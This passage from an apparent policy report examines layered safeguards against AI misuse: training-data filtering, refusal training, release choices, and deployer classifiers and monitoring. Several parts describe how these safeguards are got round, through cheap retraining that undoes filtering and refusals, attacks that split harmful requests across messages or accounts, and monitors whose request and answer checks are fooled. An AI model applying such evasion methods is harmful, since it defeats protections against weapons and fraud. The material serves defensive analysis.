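The arithmetic so far allows for an extra layer that achieves little, but not for one that does harm. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that extra guards could make a nuclear site less secure through common-cause failure, shirking and overcompensation. He was writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when US experts were urging Congress to put more guards around nuclear sites.

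Adding a component can also introduce a new source of common-cause failure, which the beta-factor model here does not cover, because the new component can itself make all the others fail. Sagan's example, which Farnam Street reproduces, is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures destroy the remaining engines, perhaps by starting a fire. If engine failures are rare, the risk of losing all power is about a fifth lower with two engines than with one, but about a fifth higher with three. Similarly, each extra guard hired at a nuclear site increases the chance that one of them secretly works for the attackers.

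Adding a purely technical layer, such as another classifier, rarely disables the safeguards already in place. Layers can weaken one another when people connect them. If a chemical supplier waives its own check for any customer an AI company has approved, one mistaken approval gets that customer past both checks, and the mistake becomes more useful to an attacker with each further firm that accepts the approval. Extra layers also add employees and contractors who know how the safeguards work or can switch them off. Designers therefore need to consider what a new safeguard has access to, as well as what it stops.

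Shirking happens when people put in less effort because they expect others to catch what they miss. Unlike a backup brake, a safety team might do this. Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Someone had apparently installed switches upside down, and more than 100 people took part in reviews of the spacecraft without catching the error.

This could easily happen with AI. A developer may put less work into refusals because deployers run filters, a small deployer may skip the filters because it trusts the developer, and a supplier may assume that somebody else has already checked the customer. In the worked example, adding a third independent layer would bring no benefit if it led everyone to relax and each layer's leak rose from 10% to about 22%. If a tenth of failures were shared, a rise to about 15% would be enough to cancel the benefit. Automated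 safeguards can weaken in the same way, because people decide how strict a classifier should be and whether to keep it up to date.

But nobody knows how strong this effect is. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed that Sagan's result depended heavily on how he modelled this effect. Sagan assumed that each extra guard took 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six was completely ineffective. When Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, the force was much more effective than in Sagan's model and never collapsed. When he multiplied by 0.95, the force's effectiveness soon approached 100% as guards were added. He found no public data to decide between these versions, and recommended learning from exercises in which mock attackers test guard forces of different sizes.

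Bunn also pointed out that people can work better when others share the job. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. The same may be true of suppliers. A firm that checks its customers while every competitor sells without asking questions loses business and protects nobody, so it has more reason to check carefully once its competitors do too.

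Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the safeguards seem to allow it. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol worried that cold weather would affect a rubber O-ring sealing a joint in the booster rocket. Four senior managers at the company first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a backup ring. The cold made both rings fail. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision to launch to NASA's rules and engineering culture, which she argues had gradually made risky flights seem acceptable.

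Of Sagan's three dangers, overcompensation probably applies most directly to AI companies, because they use safeguards to justify releasing more capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Releasing them can be reasonable, but only if the safeguards stop as much as the company believes.

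Suppose a company has two layers of safeguards that each miss 10% of misuse attempts. It adds a third like them and, because of this, releases a model that would do five times as much harm per successful misuse. The company would make the same decision for the same reasons whether or not the layers fail independently. If they do, the share of attempts that get past every layer drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the expected harm halves. If they share a tenth of their failures, that share drops only from 1.81% to 1.07%, and the expected harm nearly triples.

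Other researchers have doubted parts of Sagan's argument. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested all three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guarded site. Only common-cause failure, in the form of guards working for the enemy, reduced security by itself. Shirking alone wasted money, but it also worsened the damage from disloyal guards. Overcompensation did not reduce security directly, but it kept the site close to the point where something else could. The simulation's numbers were also assumptions, so it can show how the mechanisms interact but not how large they are in practice. Increasing managers' capacity to supervise guards along with the number of guards prevented the decline in the model. An AI company that adds filters,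 reviewers and contractors likewise needs someone with the time and authority to check them.

Norman added a fourth danger, that the most dedicated employees get round security when it interferes with their work. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. Honest users of AI systems have similar reasons to get round safeguards. A laboratory that has to wait weeks for each researcher to be approved may let them all share one approved account, and the deployer then no longer knows who is asking.

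## What model developers can do: training data, refusal training and release

A developer chooses its model's training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and decides who gets access to it. These decisions affect the safeguards that others can apply later. A deployer's filters have less to catch if the training data excluded a dangerous subject, and if the developer publishes the weights, people may run the model themselves without any deployer.

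### Removing dangerous material before training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large collection of text. Data filtering removes dangerous material from that collection before training. People can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so the developer needs an automatic method that uses little computing power to find the dangerous ones.

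*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed public account of how to filter training data, in this case to keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to a shorter post by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind the project. Roughly nine documents in ten passed this check. A classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing that training the model required, could then examine the rest and return harmless biology papers to the collection. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

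O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on the same amount of filtered or unfiltered text. They compared the models on multiple-choice biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, when guessing should score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense outside biology.

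The harder test was retraining, since anyone who has a model's weights can train it on the material the developer left out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Models whose safeguards were added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it but had no effect on the filtered models.

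Filtering training data does not help when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well once they could read each paper's abstract. A deployer that connects a filtered model to a web search tool may therefore restore much of what the developer removed. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for a document can also read it without the model's help. This limits the risk the model adds, though less so if the person would otherwise need an expert to explain the document.

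### What filtering loses, and where it works best

Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering reduced the model's lead over chance by 33%. The unfiltered model was not much better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knew the subject well. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on harmless tests, and left for future work the question of whether filtered models resist retraining.

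Their comparison of filters may be more useful to other developers than the headline figure. A large model given written instructions was the best at sorting artificial examples into harmful and harmless. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training documents, a model trained on the documents that passed scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained without filtering. A developer therefore has to test a filter by training a model on the documents it keeps, as well as measuring how well it sorts them.

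Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the text it is meant to catch, but that 56% of what it flags is harmless. Standard tests may miss the effects of losing that harmless text. In Anthropic's experiment, an overly aggressive filter did the most damage in ordinary chemistry and biology, so overfiltering mainly hurts scientists in those fields.

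Developers can discard less useful training data by filtering out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A news report on a disease outbreak could then lose its medical passages but keep its account of the war that caused the outbreak. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models small enough for them to train show little dangerous ability. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, although the biggest commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment.

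Developers can also let the model learn the material but keep it where they can remove it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training, virology text always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the model's shared core. Switching the module off afterwards removed about as much virology knowledge as filtering would have. One training run produced five versions of the model, one with no module and four with one each, using about a fifth of the computing needed to train five separate models on filtered data.

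The modules also worked better than filtering when data was poorly labelled. When half of the training data had no labels, filtering let most of the unwanted knowledge through, but much of the unlabelled virology text still ended up in the virology module. Shilov and colleagues had found a similar tolerance for labelling errors in a smaller model, though their method used 6% more computing. A developer could give a vetted vaccine laboratory a model with the virology module and everyone else the same model without it. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and do not know whether later training, including refusal training, would weaken the separation.

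All of these methods suit specialised knowledge, such as facts about an unusual virus, which appear in few documents and which most people would not miss. General skills are learned from across the training data. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible where an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, as in coding. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the person means to repair it or exploit it. Switching off Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting research papers on the subject, but a model can be bad at that and still write working code. A developer that removed enough code from the training data to prevent hacking would lose the coding assistant that many customers pay for. It also could not filter out the ability to write a persuasive letter, which is most of what a fraudster needs.

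O'Brien and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge from its tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need some familiarity with abuse to recognise and avoid it, but doesn't need to know a dangerous recipe to avoid revealing it.

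### How long the ignorance lasts

The amount of retraining needed to undo data filtering varies widely between experiments. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted about 300 million tokens of retraining. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens to restore a much smaller model's knowledge of biology. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a filtered model with a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens of medical text.

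Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi considered the filtered model recovered once it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of such papers long before it learns the facts, which O'Brien and colleagues tested with questions. A developer's claim that its filter resists retraining therefore means little unless the developer also says what the model had to relearn.

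Glarou and Jaggi tested a way to strengthen filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model not to predict some of the removed text correctly. The model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, more than 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The method caused little loss elsewhere. The advantage was smaller on medical questions, where a model filtered by token did as well by the end of a longer attack. O'Brien and colleagues tried a different supplement, training models on deliberately false biology, and found that it often improved their scores on the dangerous questions.

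Data filtering appears to be cheap to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and some already leave out data on viruses as their main safeguard. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Retraining on the missing sequences reversed nearly all of the effect, for at most about $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

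Both estimates assume that the misuser already has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The harmless stand-in material they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore offers real protection against novices, who are the main concern in many assessments of biological risk, but very little against a well-equipped laboratory.

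A filter on one open-weight model also does less to prevent misuse if another model of similar ability has no filter, because a misuser can download that one instead.

### Training a model to refuse

After pretraining, the developer teaches the model to behave as an assistant, which includes declining harmful requests. People write examples of good answers and then compare pairs of the model's answers. A second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer uses its scores to train the assistant. If people consistently prefer a refusal when a user asks how to poison someone, and a helpful reply when a user asks about food poisoning, the assistant learns to treat the two requests differently.

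Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also have an AI model rate the answers against written rules. They then hire testers to look for harmful requests that the model still answers, and add these adversarial examples to the training data, each paired with the response the model should have given. Each round deals with the requests that testers found, and may also deal with similar ones they missed if the model generalises well enough.

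Questions about dangerous substances, like requests for phishing emails, are hard to refuse because the model lacks context. A parent and a poisoner can both ask which household products are dangerous to mix, and the correct answer is the same for both. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour leaves grey areas that people can exploit, and they did not try to draw one.

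Refusing everything in the grey area would turn away far more honest people than misusers. Suppose one in 10,000 questions about toxic chemicals comes from a would-be poisoner, and the model refuses 90% of those questions and 1% of the others. In a million questions, it would refuse 90 from poisoners and about 10,000 from honest users. These figures are illustrative, but the imbalance appears whenever misuse is rare. A nurse or chemist who is refused may also switch to a model with weaker safeguards, in which case the first developer loses a customer without making anyone safer.

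A partial answer is often enough. A model can explain which products are dangerous together and what to do after an accident, but leave out the quantities. This gives a parent the safety information they need without giving much help to someone planning a poisoning. It works less well for a scientist who needs the omitted details, and who therefore needs some way to prove their identity.

Data filtering could make refusals harder to teach, since a model that was never trained on a subject might not recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Models whose training data had been filtered by token refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in mistaken refusals. The model whose data had been filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as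 often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models were separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which would also explain why filtered models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another. A developer would probably have trouble training a filtered model to answer some questions in the filtered field and refuse others.

Refusal training is the weakest of the developer's safeguards against a determined person. It changes how the model responds but leaves the ability intact, so anyone who finds the right wording can still use it. The ten-try attacks described earlier show how often people manage this. With open weights, a misuser can instead retrain the model to undo such safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, put this at a few hundred training steps, at negligible cost.

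Developers usually publish refusal rates in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. A high rate on a fixed list of requests is weak evidence, because misusers are not limited to that list and can keep trying. Interpreting the rate requires knowing whether testers could rephrase a request after a refusal and whether separate classifiers were running during the test. The rate of mistaken refusals matters too, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests.

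Refusals are still useful. Most people who type a harmful request on impulse will not spend days looking for a way round a refusal, and each refusal gives the deployer a reason to look more closely at the account. Refusals work best when a deployer is monitoring use, and whether that happens depends on how the developer releases the model.

### Closed, staged or open release

How a developer releases a model determines which other safeguards still work. Staged access falls between a fully closed service and open weights. The developer starts with a small group of users and admits others later, so that it can learn how people misuse the model while it can still withdraw it.

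| Safeguard | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Stays in place | Lasts until someone retrains the model on the missing material |
| Refusal training | Stays in place, though some wordings get past it | A little retraining removes it |
| Classifiers around the model | Can check every request and answer | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Monitoring and customer checks | The deployer can watch accounts and close them | None for a private copy |
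| Repairs and withdrawal | The developer can change the model or switch it off | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Checks by outside gatekeepers | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can run classifiers and check its customers like any other deployer. The right-hand column describes misusers who avoid such companies and run the model themselves.

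Developers can also stage access to part of what a model knows, for example by using removable modules. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way: training the model without the dangerous material, keeping that material in a separate database, and letting the model consult it only when working for trusted users. This would turn the main weakness of filtering into an advantage. Staging access to hacking abilities is also meant to give defenders a head start (see "What cybersecurity defenders can do").

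The time gained by keeping a model closed depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI measures the lag on an index that combines many tests of ability, and the average gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

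The lag of open-weight models differs between abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that in October 2026 the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. The newsletter Interconnects cautions that both Epoch's index and a US government comparison test models in simple, standard set-ups, without the coding tools that the models learned to use, so the practical lag could be larger or smaller. These figures also don't measure how much models help with weapons, where the lag could be longer if an open-weight developer filters its training data well.

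If the figures are roughly right, a closed model's refusal to provide a general ability delays misusers by at most about half a year, unless open-weight developers also withhold that ability. Banks, platforms and suppliers should therefore plan for misusers whose models have no working safeguards.

### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have benefits that a closed service cannot fully match. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. A business that has built a product on the model can keep using it if the developer raises the price or withdraws the service. O'Brien and colleagues also list transparency, open research and less concentration of power among the benefits. Without open weights, a few companies would decide who may use the technology and for what.

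The research in this section shows how heavily safety work relies on openness. Outsiders can learn how much retraining a safeguard withstands only if they can retrain the model. Customers of a closed model have to trust its developer far more. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that outsiders could run such tests, but withheld the material they had filtered out.

Safeguards inside a model also give power to whoever designs them. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that data filtering can suppress any information its controller considers unwanted. Filtering the public data that other developers use could affect their models without their knowledge. A person using a filtered model can't easily tell whether a gap in its knowledge is due to safety, politics or chance. These risks are a good reason to require developers to disclose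 what they filter, but a weaker reason against filtering a narrow set of weapons topics, because a developer can describe those topics publicly without revealing the details.

Whether these benefits justify publishing a particular model depends largely on whether society could recover from the worst harm it would help someone cause. To identify that harm, the developer should test the model as a misuser could modify it. Before publishing the weights, the developer can remove the model's refusals, retrain it on the dangerous subject with as much money as a misuser could plausibly spend, and measure what it can then do. Even a careful test gives only a minimum estimate of what a misuser could get the model to do, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks, because someone else may find a better method.

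### Signs of failure and what to tell deployers

A developer's safeguards can weaken even if the model doesn't change, because attack methods improve and computing gets cheaper. One sign is that testers need fewer tries or less retraining to get past them than they did at release. Another is that many people download a modified copy with its refusals removed, which the sites discussed in "What hosting sites, app stores and social platforms can do" are well placed to notice. If a model suddenly does well on a subject that was filtered out of its training data, it has probably gained access to the information elsewhere, perhaps through a new search tool. A rise in complaints from honest users may mean that the developer has tightened refusals to make up for a weakness it has not fixed.

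Deployers can compensate for such failures only if they know about them, and developers have told them little. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how they removed it, or how well the filtering worked. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies withhold such details for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. OpenAI did disclose that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model.

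A deployer deciding which safeguards to add needs to know at least the following:

- which subjects the developer filtered, and how the finished model scored on them
- whether the model can use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies
- how much retraining the safeguards withstood, and what the testers counted as recovery
- how often the model refuses harmful and honest requests, and how hard the testers tried
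- which safeguards the developer assumes that the deployer will run
- which weaknesses the developer has found since release, and which versions have them

The item about assumed safeguards is the easiest to leave out, and omitting it encourages the shirking described earlier. If a developer tested its model with classifiers on and a small deployer runs it without them, the published results do not apply to the version that deployer's customers use. The developer may have to share the details of a weakness privately, because a public description could help people exploit it. But it can announce publicly that a safeguard no longer works as claimed, so that every deployer, including those it has never heard of, knows to add its own.

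## What deployers can do: filters, monitoring and customer checks

A deployer can watch a customer's requests and the model's answers as they happen, so it can intervene at several points. It sets rules and checks who is signing up, then screens each exchange, looks for patterns over longer periods, and has people review the most worrying cases before it suspends an account.

### Usage rules and customer checks

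Usage rules determine what every later safeguard is designed to detect, but they stop almost nobody by themselves, because someone planning an attack can accept the terms and ignore them. Under the biology rules in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, the model was to refuse all help with weaponisation, which has almost no legitimate use. It was also to refuse detailed practical help with "dual-use" work, such as altering or growing infectious agents, which vaccine researchers also do. It could still give general scientific explanations.

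OpenAI used this one scheme to train the model, build the monitors around it and pick out accounts for review. That keeps the safeguards consistent, but a danger that the scheme omits may get past all of them, which makes the scheme a possible source of common-cause failure. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it trained the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that their failures would be less closely linked, but separate training can't fix a gap in the scheme that both follow.

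Customer checks, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC, range from confirming an email address to examining an identity document or an organisation's reasons for wanting access. OpenAI reserved the right to ask firms for payment or identity information before they could use GPT-5 through its API. Such a check establishes who a customer is, but not what they intend to do. It helps mainly by making it harder for banned customers to return under another name, and by giving investigators a name to start from if something goes wrong.

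Every customer check turns away some honest people. Some have no bank card or accepted document, and others don't want their name attached to questions about their health or employer. It therefore makes sense for deployers to keep checks light for ordinary use and save the demanding ones for the most dangerous capabilities.

### Anthropic's classifiers and what they cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published in January 2025, describes the best-known design for screening individual exchanges. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used it to generate many artificial examples, and trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier runs while the model is writing, so it can cut off a response partway through. When a new threat appears, the developer can revise the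 constitution and generate new examples.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the original safeguard increased computing by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic, which they say made it hard to deploy. They also found that some dangerous exchanges looked harmless when a classifier saw only the request or only the answer. Attacks that exploited this got through, but they also made the model less capable, so the attacker received worse help. Two of them cut the model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% and 49%.

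Their new system checks the request and the answer together, in two stages. A very small classifier called a probe reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model already computes as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm usually just leads to a check by the larger classifier.

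The table compares the final system with a rebuilt version of the older design and two intermediate designs. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Live queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attempts |
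|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The reduction in computing is the clearest result. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is less impressive than it sounds, because the rebuilt older design already refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

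The gain in strength is harder to judge. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious weakness. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, so luck could explain part of the difference. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions, but the same was true of the third system in the table until experts from outside the paid testing programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

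These rates also aren't block rates, since an attacker may fail thousands of times before finding a weakness that then works repeatedly. The closest estimate of a leak rate comes from a separate experiment on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, in which roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe alone, though a live attacker would probably succeed more often.

Cunningham and colleagues also provide rare evidence on whether two classifiers fail together. The probe, which works from different information, had scores that correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, though all were trained on the same kind of examples. Pairing the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers.

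### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI introduced a different two-stage design with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model works out which category of the rules an answer falls into and blocks the answer if it is too dangerous. Identifying the topic is easier than identifying a threat, so a model that uses little compute can do it for all traffic. On test data made to resemble real use, the topic classifier had a recall of 96%, meaning it caught 96% of the biology content. The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% on a deliberately difficult set that included attacks an earlier version had missed.

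By July 2026 the monitor also covered cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes classifiers that read activations in the two larger models of that family. If these detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the answer while another check runs, then either blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI reports the following recall on a new set of hard examples.

| Subject | Recall on requests | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
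|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed 5.2% of the biology examples and 19.4% of the cybersecurity ones. If the overall figure counts everything that either check caught, the two checks miss many of the same examples, because independent checks would together have missed only about 1.3% and 5%. In cybersecurity, checking the request as well as the answer raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

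The monitor does better as a second check behind the model's own refusals. Before GPT-5's release, testers on a public platform made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and reported 277 successes. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were not real successes. This suggests that the monitor catches much of what the refusals miss, but OpenAI did the review itself, and attackers trying to beat the monitor might have written different requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had unusually detailed access to GPT-5.6's safeguards. In every round of testing, it found ways past the safeguards against cyber misuse, often within hours. OpenAI says it worked before launch to fix the ones it was told about, but the institute expected to find more.

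Stricter safeguards can also lead a model to refuse more harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra the same kind of test. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

### Why most flags are false

A monitor's score on a test set is a poor guide to how many of its flags will be right in practice. When OpenAI tested its reasoning model in 2025, about 65% of what the model flagged was dangerous. But dangerous examples made up a far larger share of the test set than they do of ordinary traffic, and when misuse is rare, most flags are mistaken, as are most refusals.

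Suppose that a deployer handles ten million conversations a day, and ten of them are malicious. Its monitor catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

- real flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false flags: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one flag in a thousand is real. A slower second stage now examines the flagged conversations, keeping 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones:

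- real flags: 9.5 × 0.9 = 8.55
- false flags: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

About 8% of the flags are now correct, but the deployer catches, on average, 8.55 of the ten malicious conversations instead of 9.5.

If each flag takes a reviewer five minutes, reviewing everything flagged by the first stage alone would take more than 800 hours a day, or about 100 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the flags that remain after the second stage would take nine hours a day. The company could then have about seven specialists spend half an hour on each case.

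Automatic bans would do serious harm after the first stage, since the deployer would ban around 10,000 honest users a day. Even after the second stage, it would ban about twelve honest users for every misuser. Blocking a single answer delays an honest user by only a few minutes, so a deployer can reasonably do it on much weaker evidence. When GPT-5.6 blocks a request, OpenAI reduces the disruption further by letting the user retry it on a less capable model.

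A better catch rate, or recall, would hardly change these proportions. Even if the first stage caught every malicious conversation, only one flag in a thousand would be correct. Cutting its false alarms by 90% would raise this to nearly one in a hundred. A deployer that reports only recall therefore omits the false-alarm rate, which matters most to its honest customers.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the misuse is. If 1,000 of the ten million conversations were malicious, as might be true of petty fraud, about 90% of the flags from the same two stages would be correct. Automatic suspension with a quick appeal might then be acceptable. The same company could need human review for biology and much less of it for spam, even if its monitors were equally accurate for both.

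### From a flag to a suspension

Human reviewers are slow, but they can be better than a classifier at judging cases the rules don't clearly settle. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Authorised Microsoft employees review flagged content when the automatic system is not confident enough or the context is complicated. OpenAI has used reviewers with expertise in biological threats to decide whom to ban.

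Reviewers usually need to see more than the flagged message. A month of increasingly specific questions about a toxin, reworded after each refusal, is much stronger evidence of misuse than a single question. If honest users held ten conversations a month and each conversation had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, about one user in a hundred would get at least one flag that month. If the flags were independent, only about one in eight million would get three or more.

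Repeated flags on the same user aren't independent. A virologist asks about viruses every day and may be flagged each time for the same reason. Repeated flags are therefore strong evidence against someone with no obvious reason to ask, but much weaker evidence against a scientist. A deployer that ignored this would suspend the experts who benefit most from the model.

A deployer can respond to a risky account without banning it. When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, or remove the most sensitive abilities. Astra also has a stricter refusal setting for accounts that look risky, which makes it decline most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally answer. In serious cases OpenAI suspends or bans the account, and in extreme cases it may tell the police (see "Passing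 on warnings and deciding who must act").

These intermediate steps are useful because the deployer is usually unsure whether a user is misusing the system. A wrongly suspected programmer who can still get help with ordinary code loses much less than one locked out of an account that holds years of work. Anyone facing suspension also needs a way to appeal to a person who did not make the original decision. Appeals help the deployer too, because repeated successful appeals from one profession suggest that a classifier is mistaking that profession's normal work for misuse.

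### Split requests, many accounts and privacy

A misuser can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. A classifier that checks one message at a time will miss this even if it is very accurate, because no single message breaks the rules. The Frontier Model Forum lists this tactic as a weakness of classifiers, along with spreading the requests across accounts. The hackers in the GTG-1002 espionage case, described in "What cybersecurity defenders can do", split up their work this way.

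Deployers can look for misuse spread over many requests by reviewing longer stretches of activity. In its planning for Astra, OpenAI assesses cybersecurity risk over whole operations and campaigns, and recognises that someone may combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. In biology, deployers may have time to notice such a pattern. When OpenAI considered how someone might turn a known virus into a weapon, it concluded that the person would need to keep consulting the model for weeks or months. Even if filters miss the early requests, a later review could connect them before the project is finished. Deployers are less likely to have that time with fraud, where the misuser may want only one good script.

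Using many accounts defeats both this kind of review and the limits on retries that were so valuable in the earlier calculation. To connect the accounts, a deployer can compare payment details, devices, network addresses and patterns of use. All of these produce mistakes, since a whole university may share one network address and a family may share a card. A link between accounts is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't justify a ban on its own. Customer checks help because stolen or borrowed identities cost more than email addresses, but the checks also make buying an existing account more attractive.

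If the misuser spreads his requests over several companies, none of them sees enough to act. Better monitoring inside one company can't solve that.

Longer monitoring also means keeping more of what people write, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and business plans. Stored conversations can leak, and governments can demand them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that old logs reveal patterns that live filters miss, but that users may not want a company to keep their conversations at all. OpenAI has agreed with some business customers to keep none of the model's answers. It still screens those answers for biological and chemical danger as the model produces them, but nobody can reread them when someone discovers a new kind of misuse.

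Deployers can make review less intrusive without giving it up. They can delete most conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for longer, or store a risk score instead of the text. They can also limit which employees may open conversations and record each access. How much they need to keep depends on the misuse they want to detect, since a week of logs won't show a pattern that develops over months.

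### Tiered access for verified users

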